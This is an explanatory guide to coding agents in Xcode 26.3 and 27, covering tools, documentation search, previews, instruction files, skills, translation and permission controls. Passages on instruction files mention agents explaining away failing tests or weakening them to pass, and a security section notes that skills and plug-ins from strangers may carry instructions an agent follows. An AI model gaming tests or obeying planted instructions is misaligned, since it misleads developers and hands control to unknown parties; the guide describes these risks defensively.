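Xcode can also mark diagnostics as out of date, which it can't do with plain text. After the agent edits a file, an error from the previous build may no longer apply, so `XcodeListNavigatorIssues` labels it "stale" until Xcode determines whether the edit fixed it. Without the label, an agent might try to fix the same error twice. The tool also reports problems outside the code, such as a library that Xcode could not download.

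Some errors are hard to fix even when they are listed clearly. The compiler reports where it detected a problem, but the cause may be in another file. One missing brace can also produce a dozen errors, most of which disappear when the agent fixes the first.

### Searching the documentation

A model learns about programming interfaces from its training data, which ends at some date. A model whose data ended in early 2025 would contain nothing about Liquid Glass, which Apple announced that June. If asked to use it, the model might imitate the effect with older code or invent a function with a plausible name. The compiler would reject the invented function but accept the older code, even though the app would not look as the developer wanted.

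Apple gives the same reason for the search tool. Its June 2026 conference session *Xcode, agents, and you* explains that an agent's "base knowledge might not include the latest framework information."

`DocumentationSearch` searches Apple's developer documentation, and an agent can limit the search to particular frameworks. It returns each match's title, address, contents and score. According to an independent reference, *Xcode MCP Tool Reference*, the tool runs on the developer's Mac using Apple's machine learning software and does not search the web. The reference distinguishes this documentation from the guides for language models that Apple packages with Xcode as built-in guidance.

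The tool's description calls the method "semantic matching", meaning that it searches by meaning instead of by exact words. Apple doesn't explain the method further, but such searches usually work as follows. A small model converts each passage of text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and has learned to give similar numbers to passages with similar meanings. The search converts the query in the same way and looks for the passages with the closest numbers. A common measure of closeness is the cosine similarity between the query *q* and a document *d*:

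similarity = (*q* · *d*) / (|*q*| × |*d*|)

The top of the fraction multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the results, and the bottom divides that sum by the lists' lengths. A score of 1 means the two lists point in the same direction, and 0 means they are unrelated.

Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers, but this example uses two. Suppose the query "see-through background for a button" becomes (0.8, 0.6), an article on Liquid Glass becomes (0.6, 0.8), and an article on saving files becomes (−0.6, 0.8). All three have length 1. The Liquid Glass article scores 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.96, while the article on saving files scores −0.48 + 0.48 = 0. The search finds the right article even though the article and the query share no important words.

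This kind of search always returns the closest match, even if nothing in the documentation answers the question. It also helps only if the agent runs it. In the Landmarks demonstration, the agent searched because the request mentioned Liquid Glass by name. In the June session, it searched after a developer asked what options SwiftUI offered for tables. It therefore makes sense to name the framework in the request, especially for anything Apple has introduced in the past year or so.

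### Looking at the app through previews

A build can succeed even when text runs off the edge of a screen. To catch such faults, the agent can call `RenderPreview`, which builds the code for one screen, renders it and saves an image. The agent opens the image, compares it with the request, changes the code and renders the screen again.

Anthropic considers this most useful for SwiftUI, Apple's newer framework for interfaces, where the visual result matters most. The source file must contain a preview definition, a short piece of code that specifies which screen Xcode should draw and with what data. If a file has several, the agent chooses one by its position in the file, and if there are none, it must first write one.

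In the June session, Devin, one of the engineers, sketched a chart on an iPad, attached it to a message and asked for a line chart in the same style. The agent wrote the chart and rendered a preview to check it. According to Apple, if something looks wrong, the agent adjusts it before the developer has to step in.

A still picture cannot show whether an animation is smooth, whether a list scrolls or what happens after a tap. For example, Devin next asked for the chart to fade in, which one picture cannot confirm. A preview also shows only one device at a time. In the same session, the agent checked the new screen on an iPhone, and the other engineer, Maxwell, then started an iPad simulator to look at the tables that appear only on the larger screen.

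The data in a preview can also hide a fault. Developers often fill previews with invented values, as the engineers did with artificial workouts. A forecast with seven made-up temperatures could look perfect in a preview even if the finished app failed to get any data from WeatherKit. In the Landmarks demonstration, Ken did a better test himself when he tapped the current weather to open the forecast and found live data. The narration mentions no tests or previews by the agent, which apparently finished once the project built.

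Xcode 26.5 made previews somewhat more informative by letting an agent request variants of them, according to *Xcode 26.5 mcpbridge tools/list response* (ethanhuang13, 2026). The variant names depend on the project and device, but the variants presumably include dark mode and larger text, which developers can already choose in Xcode's preview window.

### How Claude Agent and Codex differ

Both built-in agents follow the loop described above and get the same Xcode tools. In its announcement, Apple (2026) described their abilities together and did not recommend either for particular tasks. Differences between them come mostly from their harnesses and models.

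| | Claude Agent | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Company | Anthropic | OpenAI |
| Harness | Claude Agent SDK, also used by Claude Code | Codex, also available in the terminal and as a Mac app |
| Settings file | `settings.json` | `config.toml` |

Anthropic lists subagents, background tasks and plug-ins as features that the Claude Agent SDK brings to Xcode. A subagent is a second agent that the main agent starts for part of a job. It has its own conversation and returns only its result. If the main agent needs to know where an app displays temperatures, a subagent can read 40 files and list the five that matter. The main conversation then contains that list instead of 40 files, which leaves more room for the rest of the task. The subagent's tokens still cost money, and the main agent has to rely on a report that may be incomplete.

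Background tasks let the agent start something slow, such as a long test run, and do other work while it runs. Plug-ins are packages that add instructions, commands or tools to the agent.

Apple customized Codex through its settings file, `config.toml`. The developer Jordan Morgan, quoted by Tsai, found that Apple had filled it with notes for iOS development, covering Liquid Glass and Foundation Models, a framework for using language models in apps. Claude Agent also received instructions and documentation from Apple, so the difference is mainly in how Apple delivered the material.

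By June 2026 Apple was presenting subagents as a general feature of working with agents in Xcode, so their inclusion in Anthropic's list doesn't mean Codex lacks them. Developers choosing between Claude Agent and Codex may learn more by giving both the same small task in a copy of their own project than from the list.

### Interrupting and answering the agent

In the first versions, developers had to wait for the agent to finish a task before sending another message. MacTech noted in May 2026 that Xcode 26.5 lets them queue messages, which Xcode holds until the agent has completed its current work. This suits adding a requirement, such as showing the chance of rain. To correct a mistake, it is better to stop the agent, because otherwise it will continue with the mistake until it gets to the message.

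The same version lets agents ask clarifying questions, which Apple says in its release notes, quoted by 9to5Mac (2026), will "provide more accurate results." The request for a weather forecast left several things open, including whether the forecast should cover the landmark or have its own screen, and an agent that can't ask has to guess or stop. In the June session, Maxwell asked for ideas about which statistics to show. The agent offered options, and Maxwell chose a summary and a view for each exercise. This happened in plan mode, before the agent had written any code, so a different answer would not have wasted any work.

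Version 26.5 also has a tool called `XcodeGetCurrentFile`, which returns the file open in the editor and any text the developer has selected. An agent can use it to work out what a request like "simplify this function" refers to.

The agent's results are easier to follow in Xcode 27. In 26.3, the sidebar transcript included code snippets that developers could click to go to each change, according to MacStories' *Apple’s Xcode 26.3 Release Candidate Adds Agentic Coding Tools for Developers*. Xcode 27 keeps the transcript on one side and shows new files, edits and previews in a separate pane beside it, where developers can view changes from the latest message or the whole conversation.

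### Several agents at once

In Xcode 27, developers can arrange the window to run several agents in parallel while editing files themselves, according to Apple's documentation. Each conversation has its own context and transcript, so a long discussion about translation takes up no context in a conversation about charts, according to AppCoda. The sidebar lists active tasks and shows which need the developer's input, according to WWDC Notes' summary of another Apple session.

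In the June demonstration, Devin asked one agent to translate the workout app into Filipino. The agent read the instructions for Apple's translation tools and divided the work among subagents, which found and translated the text in different parts of the app. Meanwhile, an agent in a second conversation added labels for VoiceOver, the feature that reads the screen aloud for blind users. Apple said the combined work would previously have taken hours.

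Those two tasks overlap because VoiceOver reads labels aloud to users, so the labels need translating too. If the second agent adds a label after the first has collected the text for translation, the label may stay in English. Two agents can also try to edit the same file. Parallel work is safest when the tasks affect different parts of the app, and the developer should build and test the project again after all the agents finish.

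In that session, the agent wrote twelve new tests for changes to the app's data models. After the tests passed, Maxwell said that they could know "with confidence that the insights view is reliable." But tests of the data models do little to check the view that displays the data. And since the same agent wrote the code and the tests, it could have made the same wrong assumption in both.

### Running the app in Device Hub

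In Xcode 26.3, the agent could build an app, run its tests and draw its screens, but it couldn't use Xcode's tools to open the app and tap a button. Some developers used separate programs to control the simulator. Xcode 27 added this ability with Device Hub, a window for managing simulators and physical devices. According to Apple, agents can check their work by interacting with the simulator there, which lets them run longer without help.

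The day after Apple released the first beta, a developer who had been using Xcode's tools from an outside agent compared the old and new tool lists. Lemeden (2026), in *What's New in Xcode 27 MCP Bridge*, counted 48 tools, up from 21. Four of the new ones control a device:

1. `DeviceInteractionStartSession` prepares a simulator or physical device and starts it if necessary.
2. `DeviceInteractionInstallAndRun` builds the app, installs it and opens it.
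3. `DeviceInteractionSynthesize` performs an action, such as a tap, a swipe, typing, pressing a hardware button or rotating the device. It then returns a screenshot and the interface hierarchy.
4. `DeviceInteractionEndSession` closes the session, which is expensive to keep open.

The interface hierarchy is a text description of everything on the screen, including each element's position. The tool's instructions require the agent to take tap coordinates from the latest hierarchy, never from the screenshot. The hierarchy gives exact positions, whereas a model that estimates them from a picture can easily miss a small button. The screenshot is still useful for judging how the screen looks.

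Other new tools help the agent diagnose problems in a running app. `RunProject` starts the app, and `GetConsoleOutput` retrieves the messages it has logged. With `InvokeDebuggerCommand`, the agent can pause the app at a chosen line and examine its values. The agent shares the debugger with the developer, so both work with the same paused app. The agent can also download crash reports from an app's users, starting with the crashes that have affected the most devices in the past 14 days.

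With these tools, an agent given the Landmarks request could do much of what Ken did by hand. It could open a landmark, tap the current weather and check that the forecast appears. If the forecast were empty, it could look in the console for an error from WeatherKit. It could also use the `AddEntitlement` tool to add the permission that WeatherKit requires.

The agent still has to choose which buttons to tap. If it tests one landmark with a good connection, it will not discover that the forecast fails when the phone is offline. Developers can get more from Device Hub by describing test cases in the request, such as opening three landmarks, rotating the device and returning to the first.

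## Giving the agent instructions and project knowledge

Every request reaches the model with instructions the developer did not type, some of which Apple wrote. Developers can add their own instructions, and in Xcode 27 they can also have the agent write a plan before it changes any code.

### What Apple tells the agent

Apple keeps its instructions for language models in text files inside Xcode. The developer Artem Novichkov copied them from version 26.3 and published them as *Xcode 26 System Prompts*. A system prompt is text that the software sends to a model before the conversation. One file, `AgentSystemPromptAddition`, covers Xcode's tools, documentation search and coding style. Another, `AgentAdditionalContext`, gives the agent the project's structure.

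According to Novichkov's summary of the rules, the model should prefer Apple's languages and frameworks, avoid recommending third-party packages unless the project already uses them, and not suggest iOS functions for a Mac app. Some of these rules predate the agents, as the blog Swift with Vincent found similar wording in Xcode 26's chat prompt. The summary also mixes rules for chat models with rules for agents. For example, it includes a rule against partial edits, which makes little sense for an agent that edits files with `XcodeUpdate`.

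Novichkov pointed out that the agents' prompt advises them to avoid Combine, an older Apple framework for handling values that arrive over time, such as keystrokes in a search field. The prompt recommends Swift's async and await instead, keywords that let a function pause until a result is ready. Novichkov, quoted by Tsai, called Combine "officially dead" but added that Apple had not formally deprecated it. The advice is reasonable for a new app. In an app that uses Combine throughout, it may lead the agent to add code in a second style, so the developer should tell the agent which style to use.

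The collection also contains 20 Markdown guides. Four explain Liquid Glass for different frameworks, and others cover topics such as 3D charts, alarms and Apple's on-device language model. Most of these features were new in iOS 26, so models' training data may contain little about them.

The guides annoyed some developers. Saagar Jha, also quoted by Tsai, complained that Apple could have written such documentation all along but did it "to help AI models instead of you." Christian Tietze was more positive in *Xcode 26 LLM Markdown Summaries Are Actually Useful for Humans*. He pointed out that the guide to `InlineArray`, a fixed-length list in Swift, explains when to use the type and when not to. Apple's ordinary documentation had no such summary, so an experienced developer would normally have looked for the original proposal to add the type to Swift.

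Tietze also guessed from the guides' inconsistent tone that a language model had written them, and hoped that someone at Apple had checked them for errors. If he is right, Apple may have put less effort into them than Jha assumed, and developers have reason to be a little more cautious about them.

### What developers can add

Developers can put instructions in several places, which differ mainly in when the agent loads them:

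| Place | When the agent loads it | Best use |
|---|---|---|
| The request itself | In that conversation only | Details of one task |
| `AGENTS.md` or `CLAUDE.md` in the project | In every conversation about the project | Rules for all work on the app |
| Xcode's folder for the agent | In every project, but only inside Xcode | Default model, personal settings |
| A skill | A short description always, the rest on demand | Long instructions for one kind of task |
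| An extra MCP server | Usually tool descriptions at the start, results when the agent calls a tool | Information or actions outside Xcode |
| A plug-in | Depends on its contents | Installing several skills, servers or subagents together |

Anything that matters only once belongs in the request. According to Apple's *Writing code with intelligence in Xcode*, developers can type `@` and choose a file or a symbol, which is a named piece of code such as a function. This saves the agent a search and prevents it from editing the wrong function when two are similar. Developers can also attach files from outside the project. To comment on a line in the list of changes, they hover over its number, click the `@` that appears and type the request. In Apple's June session, Devin used two such annotations to ask for the chart's animation and a different line color.

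Developers can put instructions in a project file instead of repeating them. In Xcode 27, Claude, Codex and Gemini all read `AGENTS.md` automatically, as do many agents that connect through ACP. For 26.3, *Xcode 26.3 + Claude Agent*, a post on the blog Fatbobman, describes using `CLAUDE.md`, the name that Claude Code traditionally expects. The post also describes switching between Claude Agent in Xcode and Claude Code in the terminal, which build the project differently. The file therefore told the agent to check the environment variable `CLAUDE_CONFIG_DIR` to find out where it was running, and then read one of two further files.

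Settings for the agent itself go in a subfolder of `~/Library/Developer/Xcode/CodingAssistant`. Apple's *Extending and customizing agents* lists `ClaudeAgentConfig`, `codex` and `gemini`. The same agents use different folders in the terminal. In the forum thread *Xcode Intelligence not accessing Claude config (mcp-servers)*, a developer found that Claude Agent in 26.3 ignored the MCP servers already set up for Claude. Apple replied that the agent reads its configuration from `ClaudeAgentConfig`.

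An MCP server that works in the terminal can fail after a developer copies its settings to this folder. Xcode 26.3 starts the agents in a restricted environment, without the developer's terminal settings, so they may not find a command like `python3`. *Xcode 26.3 + Claude Agent* recommends specifying each command's full path and any environment variables it needs. Typing `/context` in the conversation then shows whether the server has loaded.

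A skill is a folder with a file called `SKILL.md`, which begins with a name and description. The agent reads the rest of the file only if it decides from the description that the skill fits the task. Skills suit material that is long but rarely needed, such as Apple's guides. Tietze suggested packaging the guides as skills because loading them in every project would "pollute" the agent's context.

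Xcode 26.3 could already use skills, although one commentator quoted by Tsai thought they were missing. Developers put them in a `skills` folder inside the agent's folder. *Agentic coding in Xcode* recommends symbolic links, so that Xcode and the terminal share one copy. Many Swift skills are available online, and Decode's *Agentic Engineering on iOS* lists several collections, including ones by the developers Paul Hudson and Antoine van der Lee.

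Claude Agent could already use plug-ins in Xcode 26.3, and Xcode 27 gives all agents the same way to install them, under Settings > Intelligence > Plug-ins. The developer enters an address or chooses another source, then selects which components to install. Apple named GitHub and Figma, which makes design software, as the first companies to offer plug-ins. A plug-in makes sense when a team already keeps its tasks or designs in such a service. Plug-ins and skills from strangers carry security risks because the agent may follow whatever instructions they contain.

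### What the extra text costs

An instruction costs more the longer it is and the earlier it loads, because the harness resends it at every later step. A 641-word project file is about 850 tokens. At the prices assumed earlier, it would add less than two cents to the 30-step task that cost $2.55.

If the agent loaded 20 long guides of 3,000 tokens each at the start, they would add $1.17 to the cost. Loading only the one it needed, halfway through, would add about four cents. An MCP server with 20 tools, each with a 150-token description, would add about six cents even if the agent never called it.

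When Apple announced Xcode 27, its interface did not show the agent's token use. *WWDC26*, antongubarenko's notes on a question session with Apple's engineers, reports that most agents have one command that shows how full the context is and another that shows usage or cost.

### A sample project file

This is a possible `AGENTS.md` for Larder, an imaginary recipe app:

```markdown
# Larder: a recipe app for iPhone and iPad

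- Build and test with Xcode's tools, not terminal commands.
- Keep the minimum version at iOS 18.
- Code in `Sync/` uses Combine. Keep it that way.
- Run only the tests for code you changed. The full suite takes 25 minutes.
- Store all amounts in grams. Convert them only for display.
- Never skip, delete or loosen a failing test. Report it.
- After each task, explain what you changed and why.
- Before translating anything, read `TRANSLATION.md`.
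- If this file and the code disagree, follow the code and tell me.
```

Each line guards against a particular error:

| Instruction | Error it prevents |
|---|---|
| Use Xcode's tools | The agent runs a terminal command and gets a long log instead of a list of errors |
| Keep iOS 18 | The compiler rejects a newer function, and the agent "fixes" this by dropping support for older systems |
| Keep Combine in `Sync/` | Apple's prompt leads the agent to rewrite working code or mix two styles |
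| Run only relevant tests | The agent spends 25 minutes testing after every small edit |
| Store grams | One screen saves ounces and another reads them as grams, which compiles because both are numbers |
| Leave failing tests alone | The agent makes a test pass by weakening it |
| Explain changes | The developer accepts code without understanding it |
| Read `TRANSLATION.md` | The agent translates a product name or uses two words for the same thing |
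| Follow the code | The agent obeys a line that nobody updated |

The line about failing tests reflects a warning from Apple's engineers, reported by antongubarenko, that an agent might explain away a failing test, for example by blaming a debug setting. The engineers also suggested using `AGENTS.md` to make the agent explain its work.

Outdated instructions can mislead the agent. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026) describes an experiment by Xu and Wu in which Claude Code and Codex followed an outdated instruction file in about 90% of their choices. Adding one sentence to the file raised the share of choices that followed the code from 4.2% to 91.4%. The last line of the sample is meant to have a similar effect, but the file still needs to be kept up to date.

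The sample omits the folder layout because the agent can find it by looking. It keeps translation rules in a separate file, with an instruction on when to read it. Without that reminder, agents may never open the second file. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* describes another experiment, in which agents that got no reminder opened a separate policy file in only 12 of 347 runs.

### Planning before coding

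In plan mode, the agent reads the project and discusses a design but changes no code until the developer approves. Xcode 27 enters this mode when a developer types `/plan` or asks for a plan in ordinary words. The developer leaves it by typing `/exit` and choosing `/exit-plan` from the menu. In 26.3, developers could ask for a plan and tell the agent not to edit anything yet, but they had to rely on the model to comply.

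In AppCoda's example of adding a favorites filter to a list of cafes, the agent inspects the relevant files and proposes an approach before making changes. In Apple's June session, Maxwell used plan mode for a larger feature, a new tab with workout statistics. He described the features he wanted and how they should look on an iPhone and an iPad, and asked for a preview at the end. The agent wrote a plan in Markdown, which Maxwell could edit before approving.

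Apple argues that planning matters more now that agents write code so quickly, because without a plan a developer can spend the saved time repairing a poor foundation. Apple offers no measurements, but the reasoning is sound for changes that are hard to reverse. Suppose Larder needs shopping lists, and the agent plans to store each list inside a recipe. If the developer later wants one list for several recipes, the stored data and every screen that uses it will have to change. A developer who reads the plan can catch this in a minute.

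A plan for fixing a misspelled label or a crash with an obvious cause takes longer to read than the finished change. Planning is most useful when the task affects stored data, touches many files or involves a framework the developer does not know. It also helps when the request has several reasonable interpretations.

Before planning, Maxwell had asked the agent to explain the existing app in two architecture documents. He referred to them in the next conversation, and the agent read them first and updated them after building the new tab. Apple describes such documents as a map that saves the agent from exploring the project again. They can help a new colleague, but the evidence that they help agents is weak, as the tests below show.

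### The skills in Xcode 27

Apple included ten skills in the first beta of Xcode 27, according to Goldsmith (2026), in *Xcode 27 ships with agent skills, and you can export them*. Xcode can export seven of them for use with other agents:

| Skill | Purpose | Useful outside Xcode? |
|---|---|---|
| `swiftui-specialist` | Write and review SwiftUI code | Yes |
| `swiftui-whats-new-27` | Use the SwiftUI changes of 2026 | Yes |
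| `uikit-app-modernization` | Update older UIKit apps | Yes |
| `test-modernizer` | Move tests to the newer Swift Testing framework | Yes |
| `c-bounds-safety` | Prevent memory errors in C code | Yes |
| `audit-xcode-security-settings` | Check and tighten security settings | Partly |
| `device-interaction` | Operate the app to test it | No |

The other three cover translation, the coordination of translation and adjustable text size. Xcode supplies them only when a task calls for them.

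The `swiftui-whats-new-27` skill shows what such instructions can do that a compiler cannot. It covers a change to `@State`, which marks a value that a SwiftUI screen keeps and displays. This code for Larder would have compiled in 2025:

```swift
struct RecipeView: View {
    var title: String
    @State private var servings: Int = 4

    init(title: String) {
        self.servings = 2
        self.title = title
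    }

    var body: some View { Text("\(title): \(servings)") }
}
```

With the 2026 SDK, the compiler reports an error because the code uses `title` before giving it a value. The correct fix is to remove `= 4` from the declaration. The more obvious fix, swapping the two lines in `init`, lets the code compile, but the screen then shows four servings instead of two because SwiftUI ignores the second value. An agent that relies on the compiler would stop at this wrong fix, and Apple warns against it in its skill. Goldsmith suspects that someone at Apple had watched an agent make this mistake.

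Van der Lee (2026), in *Using Xcode 27’s Agent Skills in Claude, Codex, and Cursor*, exports the skills with one Terminal command:

`xcrun agent skills export ~/.agents/skills`

Many agents look for skills in this folder, but may need a restart to find them. The command requires Xcode 27 or later, so a developer with several versions must first make the new one active. Goldsmith used a slightly different form with `--output-dir` and found that the export failed without the folder's full path. The exported copies don't update automatically, so van der Lee recommends running the command again often.

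Van der Lee found that skills work anywhere if they only require the agent to read and edit source files. He uses several in the code editor Cursor without Xcode running. The security audit is designed to use Xcode's tools for changing build settings, so in other editors the agent has to edit the project file directly. The `device-interaction` skill is useless in other editors because the agent has no tools for operating the device. Goldsmith also concluded that the first five skills work outside Xcode, but considered the other two merely good reading there.

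### Translation by subagents

Translation is the most elaborate job for which Apple supplies instructions. Apple's *Translate your app using agents in Xcode* (2026) shows the process with the Landmarks app. When the engineer Avery asks for Canadian French, the agent and Xcode take these steps:

1. Xcode adds the language to the project and builds every part of the app to find all the text that users see.
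2. Xcode collects this text in string catalogs, files that hold each phrase and its translations.
3. The agent selects the phrases that need translating and divides them into batches.
4. A subagent translates each batch.

Xcode shows each subagent where the app uses a phrase, how the app words similar phrases and, sometimes, the phrase's translations in other languages. This matters for a word like "book", which can mean something to read or label a button that reserves a room. Xcode also gives the subagent the plural forms that the language requires. Goldsmith found that the translation skill includes style guides for 14 languages and regional variants.

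The first translation of "landmarks" was *lieux d'intérêt*. It was correct, but Avery preferred *attraits*, a word the Canadian tourism industry uses, and asked the agent to change it. When Avery later added a feature in a new conversation, the agent used *attraits* again. It had no access to the earlier conversation, but Xcode had guided it to the existing translation.

Developers can set such preferences in advance by putting a glossary, a list of names to leave untranslated or a description of the tone in `TRANSLATION.md`. Apple recommends mentioning this file in `AGENTS.md`, so that the agent reads `TRANSLATION.md` only when translating.

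A developer may be unable to judge an agent's translations into a language such as Thai, so Apple advises asking native speakers to test the app. It also warns that models may do worse in languages that are rare in their training data. According to Apple's *Localizing your app using agents*, Xcode labels the agent's translations "Machine Translated", which helps reviewers find them. The agent can check the layout itself. In Avery's demonstration, it rendered a preview in French and found a sentence that no longer fit on the screen.

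### Whether instructions improve results

Researchers have tested project files mainly on Python code. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara et al., 2026) tested four combinations of agent and model, including Claude Code and Codex, on 138 tasks from 12 projects whose developers had written such files. The agents attempted each task without a file, with the developers' file and with a model-generated one. The developers' files raised the success rate by 2.4% and the generated files lowered it by 2%, but both differences could easily be due to chance. The generated files also increased the cost by 23%.

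The agents did follow the instructions. When the file mentioned uv, a Python tool, they used it an average of 1.6 times per task, and they almost never used it otherwise. But they also ran more tests and read more files, which explains most of the added cost, since the text of a typical instruction file costs very little. Descriptions of the project's structure did not help agents reach the relevant files sooner. This is a reason to doubt Apple's claim that architecture documents save agents time, although Maxwell's documents were for a Swift app and he pointed the agent to them directly.

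*Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (Khatri, 2026) tested newer models and again found no clear effect on success. Claude Code solved 53.3% of its tasks without a context file and 55.6% with one, while Codex did slightly worse with one. With at most 17 tasks per agent, the experiment could have missed even a fairly large improvement. Agents that came close to succeeding usually failed because of a programming mistake or a poor design, not because they lacked a fact about the project.

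One instruction did seem to save time. In a project whose instruction file included a warning that the full test suite took over 20 minutes, Claude Code ran the suite 2.44 times per attempt instead of 3.67 and finished about 23% sooner. This result comes from five tasks, and Codex showed no such gain, but the warning could plausibly have caused the saving, and a similar line takes almost no effort to add.

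Skills have done better in tests, provided that people write them. *SkillsBench* (2026) found that human-curated skills raised success rates by 18 to 25 percentage points in three combinations of agent and model, while skills the agents wrote lowered them by 8 to 12 points. In *Skill∞* (2026), a later study on the same benchmark, curated skills raised the success rate by less, from 45.5% to 56.4%. Skills that a model had repeatedly tested and revised raised it to 60.7%, so the problem with agent-written skills may be that they are unchecked first drafts.

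These skills came with the benchmark's tasks, so a general skill such as `swiftui-specialist` will probably help less. A skill's length also matters. *SoK* (2026), a survey that uses earlier SkillsBench results, reports a gain of 18.8 points from focused skills of moderate length and a loss of 2.9 from exhaustive ones.

Instructions may help mainly when they supply something the model lacks, which would explain the difference between project files and skills. Python is common in training data, and much of a typical project file repeats what an agent can find in the code. Added instructions are probably more useful for Apple's newest frameworks, but that is an inference from tests on other kinds of work.

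Even a good skill can be wrong for some models or projects. In *Signal or Noise?*, Yang (2026) tested 31 public web development skills on 1,000 tasks and found that the best skills for one model were often not the best for another. Skills lowered performance mostly on easy tasks. In the skills that helped, rules about what to avoid were more useful than long examples. Apple's warning about `@State` is a rule of this kind.

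## Limiting what the agent can run, read and send

An agent in Xcode can run commands and code on the Mac, read files, and send what it reads to the company that runs the model. Each of these has its own controls, so limiting one does not limit the others. For example, even if a developer refuses every Terminal command, the agent can still read the whole project through Xcode's own tools.

### What the agent can run

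Apple's *Intelligence in Xcode & Privacy*, a notice developers can open from the Intelligence settings, lists "arbitrary code execution" among the capabilities Xcode can give agents. In the Apple forum thread *Agentic Coding and Privacy*, a developer asked whether this meant a backdoor to the Mac. An Apple engineer answered that agents run code in two ways, by using command-line tools and by running the code they have written into the project.

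Xcode has a permission system for the command-line tools, which first appeared in Apple's notes for the second release candidate of 26.3, as Tsai noticed. Apple includes a list of commands that it considers relatively safe. For others, the agent asks for approval in the coding assistant, and Xcode keeps a list of what the developer has allowed. Apple gives these steps for changing the list in current versions:

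1. Choose Xcode > Settings > Intelligence and click the Permissions row under Agents.
2. To allow a command in advance, click the Add button (+) under Allowed Commands, type the command and press Return.
3. To withdraw permission, select the command or tool and click the Remove button (-).

The Allowed Commands list does not control everything the agent does. AppleInsider reported that agents in the final 26.3 must request explicit access to project resources, but according to Apple's notice, Xcode grants this access automatically to agents that start inside it. In *Copilot 進入 Xcode，先分清內建能力與外部工具的權限*, a post on a Taiwanese developer site, ryanvale (2026) warns that an agent can build and test the app even if the list is empty. ryanvale adds that the list alone does not show how Xcode matches a command's arguments, or whether removing a command stops one that is already running. It is safest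 to assume that permission for `git`, the usual program for tracking versions of code, covers everything `git` can do, including discarding unsaved work.

Removing every command makes agents much less useful, the Apple engineer said, because they often combine information from several command-line tools. A developer testing the first beta of Xcode 27 emptied the whole list, expecting only more requests for approval. The developer reported in *Xcode 27 Beta 1* that the Gemini agent could then no longer read the files of one project, although it still worked in another. The deleted permissions may not have been the cause, but Xcode had no button to restore the original list, and reinstalling did not bring it back. It is worth taking a screenshot of the list before changing it.

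The permission list also does little to restrict the code that the agent writes into the project. When the agent writes a unit test and runs it, it runs code that the developer may never have read. Suppose Larder, the imaginary recipe app, had a Mac version, and the agent wrote a test that deletes old recipe files. If the test used the wrong folder, it could delete real files, and the developer would see only that the agent was running tests.

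The Apple engineer advised developers to have the agent work from sources they trust and to avoid giving the process more entitlements than it needs. Xcode won't start an agent when Xcode itself is running "in a highly elevated state," which presumably means with administrator privileges. The advice on entitlements became harder to follow in Xcode 27. Its tools let agents change entitlements, build settings and compiler flags, according to Apple's notes quoted in *Xcode 27 Announced* (Tsai, 2026). Developers should therefore check for changes to these settings as well as to the code.

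### Approving an agent outside Xcode

Agents that run outside Xcode on the Mac need the developer's permission to use Xcode's tools. The developer must first turn on "Allow external agents" under Settings > Intelligence > Model Context Protocol, according to Cursor's documentation. When an agent connects, Xcode shows a dialog with the program's name and the process number macOS assigned to it, which helps a developer with several agents open tell which one is connecting. A developer who has not started an agent has good reason to refuse the request.

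Xcode shows a new authorization prompt each time an external agent starts, and some developers find this tiresome. *Reducing the friction of using Xcode’s MCP bridge from external coding agents*, by the developer of a tool called xcodecli, describes prompts that kept interrupting work, especially after reconnecting or switching agents.

Repeated prompts can come from a fault in an app rather than from Apple's security policy. macOS showed Cursor users a dialog about access to Xcode every time they restarted the editor, even after they had clicked Allow. Cursor's staff confirmed in *Repeated macOS TCC prompt "Allow cursor-vscode to access Xcode"* that they had packaged the app incorrectly. Part of Cursor lacked an entitlement, so macOS could not store the approval. Users could only wait for a new version.

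### Permissions without an Xcode window

The fifth beta of Xcode 27 added a server that lets outside agents use Xcode's tools while the Xcode window is closed. Novichkov tested it with Claude Code in August (*Headless Xcode*, 2026). The server is off by default, and only someone with an administrator password can enable it.

The server requires two approvals, one for the agent and one for a folder. Approving the agent gives it access to every tool the server offers. This approval depends on the agent's code signature, a digital seal that identifies the program's maker, so a different program using the name Claude would not get access. Approving a folder covers every Xcode project in it and its subfolders, so approving a single project's folder is much safer than approving the folder that holds all of them. The folder approval lasts until the developer revokes it, unless the developer chooses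 "Allow for 24 Hours."

The command `xcrun mcp-server status` lists the approved agents and folders, each with an identifier that the developer can use to revoke the approval. Xcode also shows a menu bar icon while an agent is connected. The icon briefly expands into a colored badge when the agent connects, and clicking it shows the approved agents and what they are doing.

A developer can skip both approvals by enabling the server with the option `--unsafe-always-allow-all-agents`. Despite its name, the option also allows access to every folder. In Novichkov's words, it "trusts every process on the machine with every Xcode project it can reach." The badge is then red instead of blue. This option might be acceptable on a separate machine that holds one project and no private files. On a developer's everyday Mac, it creates a large risk and saves only a few clicks.

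### Approvals and sandboxes

Approvals determine when an agent has to ask for permission. A sandbox is a set of limits that the operating system enforces on a program, such as which folders it can change or whether it can use the network. If a developer approves a harmful command by mistake, a sandbox can still prevent some of the damage. CodeReport Global's *AI Coding Agent Permissions* (2026) notes that OpenAI's Codex documentation treats approvals and sandboxes as complementary.

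Apple's guide to customizing agents describes permissions for the built-in agents but no sandbox, so developers should not count on one. According to Vaughan (2026), in *Xcode 27 and Codex CLI*, Codex in the terminal has a sandbox that uses macOS's Seatbelt mechanism. The same comparison describes the built-in agents' sandbox only as "Xcode-managed."

In *Xcode 27 disabling MCP server after startup*, a developer reports that an added MCP server could write only to the project's workspace and the temporary folder `/tmp`. Ordinary file operations outside the workspace still worked, so the restriction apparently did not apply to everything the agent did. An Apple employee asked for more details but did not say whether the limit was intentional.

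Plan mode is not a sandbox either, and the model still receives information about the project.

### Which files the agent can read

Built-in agents can read the project's source code and settings without requesting permission. macOS prompts the developer for permission before the agent can access some other locations, such as the Desktop, Documents and Downloads folders.

This protection caused trouble in 26.3. In *Xcode 26.3 Claude Agent can't access Desktop folder*, drewolbrich describes accidentally refusing the permission request and then being unable to attach files from the Desktop. The request was unexpected because the ordinary Claude chat model in Xcode could read such attachments freely. According to iClarified (2026), Apple still listed the problem in the final release and told developers to change the permission in System Settings. But Claude Agent did not appear there on drewolbrich's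 Mac, and Apple's command for resetting permissions did not recognize it. drewolbrich fixed the problem by deleting the agent's entries from the database where macOS stores these decisions, then restarting Xcode and the service that reads the database. A simpler workaround is to move the file into the project's folder.

The macOS prompts cover only certain folders. They do not protect a file of passwords that a developer keeps outside those folders, or an access key inside the project.

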